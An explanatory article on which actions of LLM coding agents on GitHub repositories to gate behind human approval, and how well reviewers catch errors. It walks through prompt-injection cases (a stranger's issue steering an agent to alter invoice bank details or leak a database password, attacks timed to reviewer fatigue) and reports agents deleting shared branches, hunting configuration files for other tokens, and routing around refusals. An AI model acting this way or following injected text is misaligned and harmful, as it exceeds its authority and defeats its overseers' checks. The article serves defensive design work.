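# Human approval of LLM tools that act on software repositories: which actions to gate, and whether people catch the model's errors

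## What these tools do to a repository, and where a person can be asked

A coding agent is a large language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, with tools that let it open files, edit them, run commands on a computer and submit the result. Most of this work happens in a repository, which GitHub's *About repositories* defines as the place where a project stores its code, its files and each file's revision history. GitHub, a Microsoft subsidiary, runs the best-known site for hosting repositories and also sells Copilot, a family of language-model tools that work on them.

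Agents usually submit their work as a pull request, a set of proposed changes that stays separate from the main code until someone merges it. More than 40% of pull requests in September 2026 began as an agent's draft, up from 17% in March, according to GitHub's annual Octoverse report, as relayed in Free Press Journal's *GitHub Launches Copilot Fusion, Claims To Offer Cheaper AI Coding*.

When people wrote all the changes, the pull request was the natural place for someone else to check them. An agent's work has more places for a gate, which is a point where an action stops until a person, a rule or another model allows it. The information a person can see varies a good deal from gate to gate.

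### One task, from issue to release

Suppose a customer notices that an invoicing program prints the wrong date on exported invoices. She files an issue, a post on the repository's page that reports a bug or asks for a feature. If the repository is public, she may be a stranger to the people who maintain it.

One of the maintainers gives the issue to an agent. GitHub's *Overview of Copilot cloud agent* tells users of that agent, which runs in the background on GitHub's machines, to select "Copilot" as the issue's assignee. The maintainer can also set up an automation that starts the agent on a schedule or whenever someone opens an issue, so he need not be present when it starts.

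The agent reads the issue, searches the code for the part that formats dates, and makes its edits on a branch, which is a parallel version of the code inside the same repository. In its guide for human developers, GitHub calls a branch "a safe place to make changes", since the author can undo a mistake there and nothing reaches the main branch before a merge. The agent saves its edits in commits, each of which records a set of changes with a short message.

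Besides editing files, the agent runs commands to do things like install a library, search the files, or run the tests (small programs that check whether the code behaves as it should). Copilot cloud agent runs these commands in a temporary environment that GitHub sets up for the task. Other agents, including Copilot's "agent mode" inside a code editor, work directly on the developer's computer.

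When a user is present, an agent can show a permission prompt, a dialog that asks the user to allow one action. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, long did this by default before it ran a command or modified a file, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. Anthropic ended that default for its Pro, Max and Team plans on 14 August 2026, according to Hyrax's *Claude Code Goes Auto-Default Aug 14* (2026). In the mode that replaced it, fixed rules allow routine actions and a second model judges the rest in the user's place. On 26 October, GitHub made an assisted mode generally available in which a language model allows the requests it classes as clearly safe, while the others still wait for a person's approval, according to Thomas's *GitHub Copilot généralise les autorisations assistées dans ses outils de développement*.

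By default, the agent checks its edits before it opens a pull request. It scans the code for security faults, has another model review it through Copilot code review, and tries to fix any problems found, according to GitHub's list of the cloud agent's risks. The maintainer can also step in before the pull request exists. Since March 2026, the agent has been able to leave its work on a branch and show the full diff, a line-by-line comparison of the old code with the new (GitHub, *Research, plan, and code with Copilot cloud agent*, 2026).

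A pull request can start a workflow run, an automated job that the repository runs on a change. The job typically runs all the tests, and a similar job may later deploy the new version. These jobs often need secrets, which are passwords, keys and access tokens for other systems. GitHub's *Secrets* states that a workflow can read a secret only if the workflow's author has explicitly included it. A project can also require named reviewers to approve a job before it receives the secrets of a particular environment, so a person may have to decide at this point too.

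Starting a workflow run on someone else's change is itself risky, because the change may include the file that defines what the job does. GitHub therefore gives the ordinary run on an outsider's pull request a read-only token and withholds other secrets. By default, runs on Copilot's pull requests wait until a person with write access to the repository approves them.

The next step is review. According to GitHub's *Pull requests*, the reviewer sees the description and discussion, the commits, the results of the automated checks, and the diff. She can comment, ask for changes or approve. Copilot code review also uses a model to comment on pull requests, and since August 2026 GitHub has extended its automatic reviews to pull requests opened by bots, including Copilot's own agent (GitHub, 2026). One vendor's tools can therefore write a change and comment on it before any person has read it.

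Someone then merges the pull request, which applies the branch's changes to the main code. Many projects require a certain number of approvals first. The project then publishes a new version for its users, called a release, and every customer who updates gets whatever changes the agent made to the invoice dates. GitHub can generate the release notes from the list of merged pull requests. Since June 2026, those notes have credited both Copilot and the developer who asked it to do the work (GitHub, *Generated release notes credit you for Copilot pull requests*, 2026).

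### Commands, diffs and recommendations

The tools present a person with three kinds of object: an action about to happen, such as a command; a finished change, shown as a diff; and a recommendation from a model, such as a review comment, a severity rating or a "ready to approve" mark. These call for quite different judgements, although consent to any of them can be called "human review".

The user has to predict a command's effects to judge it, usually from a line or two of text taken out of a longer plan, while the agent waits for an answer. A diff is easier to judge in most respects. The reviewer can spend an afternoon on it, run the program, or ask a colleague, and any faulty code stays on a branch in the meantime, where it doesn't harm the main version. The reviewer can also revert the change after a merge.

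That safety covers only what the diff contains. In the invoice example, the tests might need a database password, which the agent's environment would then hold. The agent could run a command that reads the password and sends it to a server outside the project. Because the command changes no file in the repository, no commit records it, and the diff shows only a few corrected lines in the date function. A reviewer could rightly conclude that the fix is sound and merge it, or she could reject it, but the password would already have been sent. Only a check before the command ran, or a limit on what the agent could read or connect to, would have prevented this.

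GitHub's *Compromised runners* confirms that a person who can run commands on a machine that runs workflows can access the secrets the job uses and send them to an outside server. GitHub redacts secrets that appear in the logs, but warns that this is not a true security boundary. Attackers are not the only concern, since GitHub's instructions for the Copilot firewall list "unexpected behavior" by the tool, along with malicious instructions, as a way for code or other sensitive information to leak.

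A reviewer can see some of the commands the agent ran. When the firewall blocks a request, Copilot adds a warning to the pull request with the blocked address and the command that tried to reach it. Each of the agent's commits also links to a log of the session. But the warning covers only blocked requests, and the log helps only if someone opens it, after the commands have run. GitHub also acknowledges that a sophisticated attack may get around the firewall.

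Leaking secrets is one of several kinds of harm these tools can cause. Anthropic keeps an internal log of its agents' misbehaviour, and its published examples include deleting branches on a shared server, uploading an engineer's access token to an internal computing cluster, and trying to alter the structure of a live database. None of these actions would show in the diff of a pull request.

Approving a workflow run falls between the two cases. It authorises an action, but the person can first read the diff to check whether the changed code or workflow file would do harm when run. Someone who approves the run to see the test results, and only then reads the diff, loses most of the protection the approval offers.

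Recommendations are opinions about a change or an action. A reader can use one as a pointer and check the code herself, or she can rely on it. Sometimes a single setting determines which of these a project's rules require. GitHub introduced both versions on the same day (*Copilot code review can now approve pull requests*, 2026). Every Copilot review now includes an assessment of whether the pull request is ready to approve, which does not count towards merging. If an administrator turns on a separate option, which is off by default, Copilot can submit an approval that does count. Copilot's judgement may be the same in both cases, but with the option on, the merge rule accepts it as consent instead of leaving a person to decide what to make of it.

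A recommendation also doesn't show how the tool reached it. Help Net Security's *GitHub Copilot brings multiple AI reviewers to the same code change* (December 2026) described how Copilot now gives one change to several AI reviewers and merges their findings into a single review. In the lightest version, the reviewers in effect vote, and a bug that only one of them spotted can be left out for lack of votes. The more thorough versions add a reviewer that checks the others' findings and can open files outside the change. GitHub's example is a warning that an app would crash when a product was missing. This was a false alarm because a separate file already handled the case, so Copilot had reason to drop it. But a person who reads only the finished review cannot tell whether a dropped finding was a false alarm or a real bug.

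### How the model goes wrong

Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about language-model tools, distinguishes the damage agents do by accident from the damage they do because someone secretly gave them instructions. Anthropic's engineers divide the accidents into honest mistakes and overeager behaviour. These three sources of error are worth distinguishing because a person needs different knowledge to notice each.

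An agent makes an honest mistake when it has its facts wrong. For example, it takes a shared database for a test copy, or someone else's branch for its own. In the invoice task, it might correct the date for customers in London but break it for those in Tokyo. To catch the error, the reviewer has to know or find out the fact that the agent missed.

An agent may exceed its task without getting any facts wrong. Anthropic describes a user who asked an agent to "clean up old branches". The agent found branches on the shared server that matched a pattern and issued a command to delete them, although the user may have meant only the copies on his own machine. In another case, an agent ran into a login error and, without asking, began to search the configuration files for other access tokens to try. Such steps look like competent problem-solving, so a user who checks only whether a command helps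 with the job will approve them. He also has to compare the command with what he asked for.

Manipulation is mostly done by prompt injection, in which someone puts instructions in text the model will read, such as an issue or a file, and the model follows them. This works because a language model receives both its user's request and the contents of the issue as text, with no hard barrier between what it should obey and what it should only read. The stranger who reported the invoice bug could therefore try it. The *GitHub Actions Security Cheat Sheet* from OWASP, a non-profit organisation for software security, warns that this is serious when any outsider can trigger an AI assistant in a workflow that has secrets or the right to write to the repository.

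Here the person may not even see all the text that the agent read. GitHub removes hidden text from issues and comments before passing them to Copilot cloud agent, because a web page can contain text that models see and people don't. Without such a filter, the maintainer and the agent may read different versions of the same issue. Unlike the time-zone bug, an attack can also be designed to get past review. An attacker has every reason to choose instructions whose results look ordinary, and can aim them at a model that reviews the change as well as the model that writes it.

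Anthropic also lists a misaligned model pursuing its own goal as a possible cause of harmful actions, but wrote when it introduced auto mode that it did not see this in practice. The cause makes little difference to the person approving actions, who has to stop the harmful ones in any case.

### Permission, approval and attention

People often confuse permissions with approvals. A permission is what a tool's credentials allow it to do, while an approval is consent to one particular action or change. A "permission prompt" is therefore a request for approval. GitHub Agentic Workflows, a system for running agents as automated jobs in a repository, limits the agent's permissions. According to GitHub's *Security Architecture*, the agent has read-only access, and the system holds back anything it wants to write until a separate job applies it after checks. The agent cannot change the repository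 directly, even if an attacker controls it completely. If an agent instead holds a powerful token and an instruction to ask first, the token still works when the agent fails to ask or the person says yes too easily.

One well-known reason people approve requests too easily is habituation, the decline in attention to a repeated warning or prompt. Anthropic calls this approval fatigue, where users click "approve" so often that they "stop paying close attention to what they're approving". It seems most likely with commands, since one task can involve dozens of them and nearly all are harmless.

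Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's advice, or to miss what the machine did not flag, when checking for oneself would have revealed the error. It arises mainly with recommendations. For example, a reviewer who would have found the Tokyo bug unaided skims the diff because Copilot has marked the pull request ready to approve, or studies the two lines with comments and overlooks the rest. This can happen on the first day, without a long run of prompts.

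The distinction matters for design because reducing habituation can increase automation bias. If a model lets clearly safe commands through and shows the user only the doubtful ones, the user has fewer dialogs to dismiss and may read each more carefully. But the user never sees the commands that the model wrongly classed as safe, and may come to assume that nothing is wrong when no prompt appears.

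## When asking a person reduces harm: the reasoning behind gates

A gate reduces harm only if the reviewer recognises the harmful actions and can still stop them. Suppose a team's agents take N actions, a share p of them is harmful, and the reviewer catches a share c of the harmful ones (the catch rate). Then N × p × (1 − c) harmful actions get through.

Gates also have drawbacks, because each approval request takes up someone's time and some refusals are false alarms that stop harmless actions. Sheridan and Parasuraman (2000), in *Human versus automation in responding to failures*, used the same quantities to decide whether a person or a machine should watch for faults: how often each misses a fault or raises a false alarm, how common faults are, and how much good or harm each right or wrong decision does. Depending on these values, either the person or the machine can be the better choice.

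### An example with invented numbers

A hypothetical team's agents carry out 1,000 actions a week, of which 10 are harmful. If the developers are asked to approve every action and catch 20% of the harmful ones, they stop two and let eight through.

Now suppose fixed rules let 900 routine actions run without a prompt, so the developers answer only 100. The rules miss two of the ten harmful actions, and the developers see the other eight. Because they read each prompt more carefully, they catch 60% of those, or 4.8 on average. About five harmful actions now get through, including the two the rules missed, instead of eight.

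At half a minute per prompt, the developers also spend 50 minutes a week on approvals instead of more than eight hours. If they wrongly refuse 2% of the harmless actions they see, they block about two a week instead of about 20.

Showing developers fewer prompts reduces harm only if their catch rate rises as a result. If it stayed at 20%, they would stop 1.6 of the eight harmful actions they see, fewer than the two they stopped before. Since the rules send them 80% of the harmful actions, their catch rate has to rise above 25% to stop more than before. The result depends just as much on the share of harmful actions the rules send to a person. If that share were only 30%, even a catch rate of 60% would stop fewer than two.

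### What moves the catch rate

*Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) simulates a reviewer who tires. In one version, the reviewer catches every dangerous action in the first 25 reviews, 60% at the 45th and 20% from the 65th onwards. Turan tested this reviewer on 125 coding-agent actions, most of them hard to judge, with a filter choosing which ones to send for review. When the filter sent every action, 57% of the dangerous ones got through. That share was lowest, at 42%, when the filter sent 64% of all actions.

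Turan assumed this decline, as the paper states, so the simulation can't show that real people tire in this way. The assumption has some support from a company test described in Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, where people's catch rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

An attacker can also exploit a reviewer's fatigue by hiding one malicious action among many harmless requests. When Turan's filter sent 88% of the harmless requests to the reviewer, adding 50 such requests was enough for the attack to succeed 40% of the time. When the filter sent 26%, the attack failed until the attacker had added about 100.

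The catch rate also affects which actions are worth asking about, because a reviewer who misses more bad actions is worth asking only about riskier ones. Turan treats wrongly allowing an action that should be blocked as 50 times as bad as asking an unnecessary question. This ratio was chosen rather than measured, but it illustrates the calculation. If the reviewer never errs, asking is worthwhile once the chance that the action should be blocked exceeds 2%. If the reviewer catches only a fifth of such actions, that chance has to exceed 10%.

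How much a question burdens someone also depends on what else needs their attention. In *How to Ask For Permission*, a paper on smartphone permissions, Felt, Egelman and colleagues (2012) called human attention "a shared, finite resource" that careless use can exhaust for everyone. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) applies a similar idea to several agents that share one person, where each answer delays the other tasks waiting for her. It recommends that agents keep working after they ask, and withdraw any question they later answer themselves.

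False alarms waste time, and they can also make a check useless by leading everyone to bypass it. OpenAI chose to let its code-review model miss somewhat more bugs in exchange for fewer false alarms, because people bypass slow or noisy checks.

Showing fewer prompts won't help if the prompts contain too little information. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of a request to run a setup script. The command is short and looks routine, but approving it allows any code in the script to run. Even a fresh and careful reader can't judge that code from the prompt.

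A refusal may not prevent the harm, either. An interviewee in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) refused several requests, but the agent carried on by another route. In *agent-risk* (2026), one of the two gates tested would have passed if every refusal counted as a success, but it failed when the agents could try again. So c should count the harm prevented, not the number of refusals. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) also warns of approval steps that record a click but can't change the action that follows, and reports that its author's own approval queue failed an audit.

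### Two checks in a row

Many projects use one check after another, such as a model's review followed by a person's. Suppose the model misses 30% of faulty changes and the person misses 40%. If their errors are independent, 12% of faulty changes get past both (0.3 × 0.4). If the person also misses everything the model missed, 30% get through, and the person's review adds work without stopping any more faulty changes.

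A model and a new colleague could easily both miss the time-zone bug in the invoice example, since neither may know that the company has customers in Tokyo. An automated test that prints an invoice for a Tokyo customer would catch the bug regardless of what the reviewers know, so adding a different kind of check can be more useful than improving the first one.

People and models seem to miss some of the same bugs. In *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) found that the best model caught 79.6% of the bugs people had found before a merge, but only 64.2% of those found afterwards. It therefore missed about 36% of the bugs that people let through, compared with the 28% its average catch rate of 71.9% would suggest.

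The multiplication also assumes that both the model and the person check every action. That isn't true when the model allows the actions it classifies as safe and passes only the rest to a person. A harmful action then gets through if either of them allows it. If the model wrongly allows 10% of harmful actions and the person approves 40% of those she sees, 46% get through. If both checked every action and either could block it, only 4% would get through, assuming the same error rates and independent errors. The selective design may still be better, because nobody can read everything with full attention, but describing it as "the model checks and then a person checks" greatly overstates the protection it gives.

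### Four criteria for gating an action

The model leads to four questions about any kind of action. The first is whether someone can undo it, since a mistake that takes a minute to reverse does little harm.

The next consideration is whether an action's effect leaves the repository, as it does when an agent publishes a version, sends out a secret or deploys to a live system. If it does, undoing the action inside the repository doesn't undo the harm. In the tests in *Shall We Approve?* (2026), a method that relied on rollback left slightly more harm than no approval (21.2% against 19.7%), because nobody can recall a credential once it has been sent.

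The value of a prompt also depends on whether a person will review the action later. If someone will read the diff anyway, a prompt for each edit mostly duplicates that review. But a diff doesn't record every command, as the example of the stolen database password showed.

The last factor in deciding whether to gate an action is how often it occurs. A prompt that appears twice a month adds almost no work, and the reviewer is likely to read it properly. One that appears 200 times a day makes reviewers less likely to catch errors in every other prompt too.

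Felt and colleagues use a similar list, asking whether the user can easily undo an action, how severe its abuse would be, and whether the user started it. When they applied their rules to 83 smartphone permissions, 55% needed no question and only 16% needed a dialog that interrupts the user. Another 23% could be granted as part of the user's task. For example, a user who picks three photos to share gives permission for those three. Similarly, when a developer reads a pull request and presses the merge button, the decision is the task she came to do.

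*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) also lists reversibility and effects on outside systems, and adds cost, novelty and the agent's confidence that it has understood the user. It is reasonable for an agent to ask when it is unsure, but confidence is a poor reason to skip the question, because an agent that has mistaken a live database for a test copy, or is following an attacker's instructions, may be entirely confident.

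The table applies the four questions to a typical GitHub project. Its last column is based on the reasoning above, not on measurements. A draft pull request is one its author has marked as not ready to merge. A dependency is an outside library the program needs. A force-push overwrites a branch's history.

| Action | Can someone undo it? | Does the effect leave the repository? | Will a later review see it? | How often? | What follows |
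|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read files and issues | Nothing to undo | Only if the agent can also send data out | No | Constantly | No prompt; limit what it can read and connect to |
| Comment | Yes, but people may have read it | Yes, through notifications | Rarely | Often | No prompt in a private team; hold for a person in public |
| Label | Yes | No, unless the label starts a job | Rarely | Often | No prompt |
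| Close an issue | Yes, if someone notices | Slightly; the reporter may give up | Rarely | Often | No prompt, but show a list of closed issues |
| Push to its own branch | Yes | Only if the push starts a job | Yes | Often | No prompt |
| Open a draft pull request | Yes | Barely | Yes | Fairly often | No prompt; limit the number |
| Start a workflow run | Not if it sends data or deploys | Yes, if it has secrets or network access | Too late | Often | Ask if it has secrets or can deploy |
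| Edit a workflow file | Yes, until the job runs | Yes, once the job runs | Yes, if review comes before the run | Rarely | Ask before the first run |
| Add a dependency | Partly; its code may run on installation | Yes, it brings in and runs outside code | Only the name and version, usually | Sometimes | Ask, or allow from an approved list |
| Approve a pull request | Yes, until the merge | Only if auto-merge follows | Only if another approval is required | Often | Leave to a person by default |
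| Merge | Yes, unless users already have the change | Yes, if merging deploys it | Too late | Often | Ask, with the diff in view |
| Force-push or delete a branch | Only if a copy survives | No | No | Rarely | Ask; forbid on shared branches |
| Publish a release | Not for those who have installed it | Yes | Too late | Rarely | Always ask |
| Change settings | The setting, but not what happened meanwhile | Possibly, for example by making code public | No | Rarely | Leave to a person |

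The rows depend on one another. An agent can push and open drafts without a prompt because someone will review the work later. If the same agent can also approve and merge, that review disappears, and so does the reason for letting it push and open drafts without a prompt. A settings change, such as lowering the number of approvals a merge requires, can have the same effect.

The answers also depend on the project. A merge that automatically deploys the new version to customers deserves the same care as a release.

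### Four views on who should decide

One view is that a person should decide on every action. The specification of the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting language models to tools, recommends that a person always be able to refuse a model's use of a tool. This is a weaker requirement, since a person can have that power without having to approve each action. Claude Code's former default came closer to the full view by prompting the user before each command or edit. If a person decides on every action, nobody has to predict which ones will be dangerous, but people have to keep catching errors through a very large number of prompts. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* describes some users who had turned approval off altogether because they would otherwise have had to answer hundreds of prompts per session.

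A second group prefers to set a boundary with permissions and involve a person only when an agent tries to cross it. The boundary is often a sandbox, a closed environment that restricts which files an agent can change and which servers it can reach. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) cites Anthropic's report that letting actions inside a sandbox run without approval reduced Claude Code's approval prompts by 84%, and says that OpenAI's Codex and GitHub Copilot follow the same pattern. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes a related approach in which rules block dangerous actions, allow low-risk ones, and leave the rest to a person.

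A boundary works as well on the thousandth action as on the first, but it has to be set up correctly, and it doesn't prevent harm from actions it permits. For example, an agent can still delete a colleague's branch if its token allows it. A boundary also leaves people with only the unusual cases. In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) warned that automating an industrial process in this way can expand the operator's problems instead of removing them.

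Others hold that a person should approve every merge, whatever happened earlier. In *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI*, Kamalı, Haratian and colleagues (2026) expect agents to do much of the reviewing but would keep people at the key decision points, to preserve judgement, accountability and the team's understanding of its own code.

Some open-source projects require human review even earlier. LLVM, which develops software for building compilers, requires contributors to read and review everything a model wrote before asking anyone else to look at it. The contributor counts as the author, is fully accountable, and should be able to answer questions about the work. webpack's *AI Usage Policy* has the same rule, word for word.

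LLVM requires human approval as much to protect maintainers' time as to keep out faulty code. According to its *Add human-in-the-loop policy for tool-assisted contributions*, nuisance contributions written with language models rose during 2025. Under the policy, each contribution should be worth more to the project than the time maintainers spend reviewing it. For the same reason, the policy bans agents that act in the project's public spaces without human approval, as well as review tools that publish comments no person has checked. A bad comment is easy to delete, but by then a volunteer has already spent time reading it. LLVM has made one exception, for a bot that maintains a particular set of build files.

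The fourth view is that a model should replace the person. Anthropic argues this about permission prompts. Willison reports that Cat Wu, an Anthropic employee, said the risks of prompt injection and stolen data with auto mode are "far lower than the average human reviewer". For merges, OpenAI's *Harness engineering* describes a team in which people "may review pull requests, but aren't required to", and agents do almost all the reviewing. The security company StrongDM goes furthest, with the rule that "Code must not be reviewed by humans" (McCarthy, 2026, *Software Factories And The Agentic Moment*).

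### The argument of *The End of Code Review*

*The End of Code Review* (Monperrus, 2026) makes the most developed case for replacing human reviewers. It argues that agents can now serve each goal of code review more cheaply: finding defects, enforcing a common style, spreading knowledge and keeping a team aware of its code. Developers at large organisations spend 10–15% of their working hours on review, and a change often waits more than a day for a response.

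He then argues that having agents write and people review, which seems cautious, is a dead end. Agents produce long, plausible changes whose errors are hard to see in a diff, and reviewers approve them because the code looks right and the tests pass. Agents also write faster than people can read, so the queue grows and review under time pressure becomes a formality. In the model's terms, N rises and c falls.

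Monperrus offers no new experiment. Part of his evidence is that agents now solve most of the tasks in SWE-bench, a collection of real software issues, but writing fixes doesn't show that they can spot faults in someone else's. He also cites research that human reviewers mostly comment on style and small improvements. Data from Yang and colleagues partly support this, since only 865 of the 8,639 review discussions they sampled yielded a confirmed bug. But people had caught these bugs before the merge, and the best model missed about a fifth of such bugs.

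He answers five objections to his own case:

- A model may silently approve a change it doesn't understand. Monperrus would have several independent models agree before a merge, and train them to say when they don't know. This works only as far as their errors really are independent.
- A model may overlook the same security faults that it tends to write. He would give security reviews to models that specialise in them.
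- Someone may hide instructions to the reviewing model in the code itself. He concedes that no defence fully solves this, and that human reviewers don't have this weakness. He asks organisations to treat it as a major threat.
- Only people may understand whether a change fits the system's long-term design. He replies that design documents and separate architecture reviews are the place for that judgement, and that reviewers of individual changes rarely exercise it anyway.
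- Someone has to weigh the ethical effects of a change and answer for it. He assigns the ethical questions to the planning stage and to monitoring after release, with a person brought in when a model flags a change as uncertain or risky.

Hidden instructions are the hardest objection for him to meet. An attacker can look for a text that works on every model in the chain rather than picking faults at random, so the models' average catch rate is a poor guide to whether they would catch the attack. His remedy of calling in a person when a model is uncertain doesn't help much either, because a successful attack would leave the model confident.

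Despite his paper's title, Monperrus keeps human approval for high-risk changes, new architectural choices and regulated code for which a named person is legally responsible. His dispute with those who want human approval for every merge is therefore about whether routine changes need it, and whether anyone can reliably tell in advance which changes are routine. For example, a two-line edit to a date function can look routine even if it breaks invoicing for customers in Tokyo.

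Even if models caught more faults than people, there would still be the question of who is responsible for the software. Stanford Law School's *Built by Agents, Tested by Agents, Trusted by Whom?* (2026) objects that StrongDM's approach inverts how society assigns that responsibility, and that existing regulation isn't ready for it. LLVM's rule makes responsibility clear by holding a named person accountable for every contribution, but naming someone doesn't make them able to do the job. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* cites a 2022 study by Green, who compared 41 government policies on human oversight with research on how people work with computers. He concluded that people were generally unable to perform the oversight those policies assigned to them.

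## Limiting what the tool can do: comment-only access, staged writes and dry runs

GitHub designed its Agentic Workflows around limits that apply even when no one is paying attention. It announced their public preview on 11 June (GitHub, 2026).

GitHub's *Safe Outputs MCP Gateway Specification* (2026) says that requiring a person to approve each action creates a queue that defeats the purpose of automation, but that giving an agent broad write access is too dangerous. GitHub therefore lets the agent describe changes but not make them, and uses ordinary code to decide which to carry out. GitHub's engineers assume in *Under the hood* that an agent will try to read and write things it shouldn't, and that it will misuse the channels it is allowed to use.

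These documents describe what GitHub intends the system to do, but they don't show how many attacks it stops in practice. The specification, still a working draft, rates some of the defences, such as masking known secrets ("High") and searching for text that looks like a password ("Medium"). Those ratings are the designers' judgements, not measured results.

### A workflow that may post one comment

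The author of a workflow writes a text file with settings at the top and instructions to the agent below them. This one responds to new issues:

```
---
on:
  issues:
    types: [opened]
permissions:
  contents: read
  issues: read
safe-outputs:
  add-comment:
    max: 1
---
Read the new issue. Post one comment that asks for any
details a maintainer would need to reproduce the bug.
```

The first setting starts the workflow when someone opens an issue. The permissions let the agent read the code and the issues. The last block lists the changes the workflow may make, here a single comment per run. The workflow's author has to declare the comment because, according to GitHub's *Safe Outputs*, a workflow that declares no output may create one issue by default.

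GitHub's compiler turns this file into several jobs with different permissions. In GitHub's outline of a comment workflow, the first job checks that whoever triggered the run is authorised, and cleans the incoming text. The second runs the agent with read-only access in a container, an isolated environment on the machine. A third job, with no permissions, checks the agent's output for malicious content. Only the last job can write to issues, and it runs ordinary code instead of a model.

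The container also keeps secrets away from the agent. Normally, the parts of an automated GitHub job aren't isolated from one another, so an agent that can run commands could search the machine's settings and files for passwords. Agentic Workflows keep the important credentials in other containers. A proxy holds the key to the language model and forwards the agent's requests to the model, and a gateway does the same for other tools. A firewall limits the agent's internet access to a list of permitted domains.

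"No secrets" is not strictly true, since the specification allows the agent a read-only GitHub token. Code in the container can also send requests through the proxy, but it can't copy the key. GitHub acknowledges that agents are less useful without secrets, because coding work needs broad access to tools and scripts. In the invoice project, for example, an agent without the database password couldn't run the tests that need it.

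### A manipulated agent asks for a pull request

Suppose a stranger's issue contains instructions that lead the agent to change the bank details on every invoice and to open a pull request with the change. With the configuration above, the attempt would go as follows:

1. The agent edits the file. Nothing prevents this, but the edit exists only in the temporary copy of the code in its container.
2. The agent tries to open a pull request. The system gives it tools only for the declared outputs, so the call fails with a "method not found" error.
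3. Suppose the request reaches the list of pending changes by some other route. The job that applies the list can write to issues, but it can't write to the repository's code. It therefore can't create a branch with the altered bank details.
4. The agent falls back on the comment it may post, and addresses it to a busier issue where more people would read it. The job ignores the issue number the agent supplies and uses the issue that started the run, because the author allowed no other target.
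5. The job cleans the comment and posts it.

The attacker ends up with only one comment, under their own issue, and this limit doesn't depend on a maintainer noticing the attack. If the agent had requested three comments, the job would have rejected all three, because the specification doesn't allow partial execution of a request that exceeds the limit.

The "one comment and nothing else" limit has one exception. If an agent reports that it couldn't complete its task, by default the system opens or updates an issue to track the failure. The author can turn this off.

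The protection depends on what the workflow's author declares. GitHub also offers outputs that approve a waiting workflow run and, experimentally, merge a pull request. Adding those lets a manipulated agent request far more. Anyone who can edit the workflow file can change its limits. The system checks that nobody has altered the settings since compilation, but it relies on code review and branch protection to catch a bad change made before that. It also relies on the containers and the firewall, and GitHub warns that the guarantees built on them may no longer hold if an attacker breaks out.

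### The threat-detection job

The job between the agent and the writes uses a model by default. The model receives the agent's requests, any code changes and the original instructions. According to GitHub's *Threat Detection*, it then answers three yes-or-no questions about whether it sees a prompt injection, a leaked secret or malicious code. A single "yes" or a crash stops every write, so an attacker can't get a write through by crashing the check.

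By default, the job uses the same AI engine as the agent, so the same text may fool both. Authors can reduce this risk by adding a conventional scanner that searches for passwords or known faults.

Even so, relying on a model's judgement is fairly safe here, because a request that the detector wrongly passes must still meet the declared limits. In the example, the pull request wouldn't be created even if the detector approved it. When a model's approval counts towards a merge, no such limits apply if the model is wrong.

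The October specification also describes a more lenient warn mode, in which the system drops suspicious requests to merge, close or label something. If the agent asks to push code to an existing pull request, the system opens a new one for review instead. It still publishes suspicious comments, with a prominent caution added. That may be enough for bad advice, but it is a poor response to a leaked password, which anyone can copy before a maintainer responds.

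Workflows that may open pull requests have another safeguard, a fixed rule that checks, without using a model, for changes to files that list dependencies, define automated jobs or instruct agents. *Threat Detection* gives two accounts of the default response. In one passage the request fails, but in the table of options the pull request opens with a review asking for changes. Either way, a person has to step in before such a change can be merged.

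### What a comment can still do

Giving a tool access to comments alone is hard. On GitHub, a token that can comment on issues can also edit and close them. A "comment-only" bot that holds this token directly can therefore still edit or close issues, and someone who took control of it could close every issue in the project.

Agentic Workflows solve this by giving the token to a job that can only post the comment. A team with its own bot can do much the same by having the model return text that a short script posts. The Agentic Workflows specification also lets an author give the comment job a separate GitHub App, a machine identity with its own permissions, so that if the job has a fault, its credentials can't be used to start other workflows. Another setting restricts tools that review pull requests to commenting, so they can't approve them.

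A comment can still do harm in at least three ways: as spam, as misleading advice or as a leak.

The limit on the number of comments reduces spam, but it applies to each run separately. If someone opens 200 issues in an hour, the example workflow could post 200 comments without exceeding its limit of one per run. A project that expects this also needs a limit across runs. The system also restricts each comment to 50 links and 10 mentions, the "@name" tags that notify people. It disables mentions of anyone except the issue's author and people the workflow's author has allowed.

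Comments can also affect other software. Many bots run commands from comments that begin with a slash, so the cleaning step disables those commands. It also removes hidden text and invisible characters, which makes it harder for a manipulated agent to leave instructions for the next one. Labels need similar care because some projects use them to start jobs. GitHub lets authors block labels by pattern, and the block applies even to labels on the permitted list.

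Cleaning a comment cannot ensure that its advice is correct. If the agent tells the customer to fix her invoice dates by turning off a security check in the program, the comment passes because it contains no link, password or command to a bot. The specification acknowledges that an agent may post plausible but inappropriate content within its limits, and recommends monitoring and periodic review. By default, a footer identifies the comment as AI-generated, which may make some readers more careful, but the advice still appears on the project's own page.

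A leak can be worse, because deleting the comment doesn't undo it. GitHub can redact secrets it recognizes, but it may miss unfamiliar or disguised ones. Redaction also doesn't cover other confidential information, such as a customer's name or an unannounced product. The danger is greatest when an agent reads private repositories and posts comments in public ones. Aident's *How to Secure GitHub Agentic Workflows Against Prompt Injection* reports that in July 2026 the company Noma Security demonstrated an attack on this kind of setup, starting from a public issue.

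The October specification requires workflows that handle private data to refuse public destinations by default. An author can make an exception, except in the compiler's strict mode. A simpler safeguard is to give workflows that respond to strangers no access to private data.

### Limits on what the agent reads

Another way to prevent manipulation is to keep untrusted text from reaching the agent. GitHub Next's *Control what your agentic workflows see with integrity filtering* describes a system that sorts content into trust levels based on who wrote it and whether a maintainer has endorsed it. Each workflow sets the lowest level its agent may read.

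| Level | What it includes |
|---|---|
| Merged | Merged pull requests and commits on the main branch |
| Approved | Content from owners, members and collaborators; everything in a private repository |
| Unapproved | Content from contributors, including first-time contributors |
| None | Content from anonymous users and new users with no history |
| Blocked | Content from accounts the project has blocked |

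GitHub Next recommends the "merged" level for agents that review or restructure code, and "approved" for those that update documentation. It suggests "unapproved" for agents that sort new issues, so they can read what the community reports.

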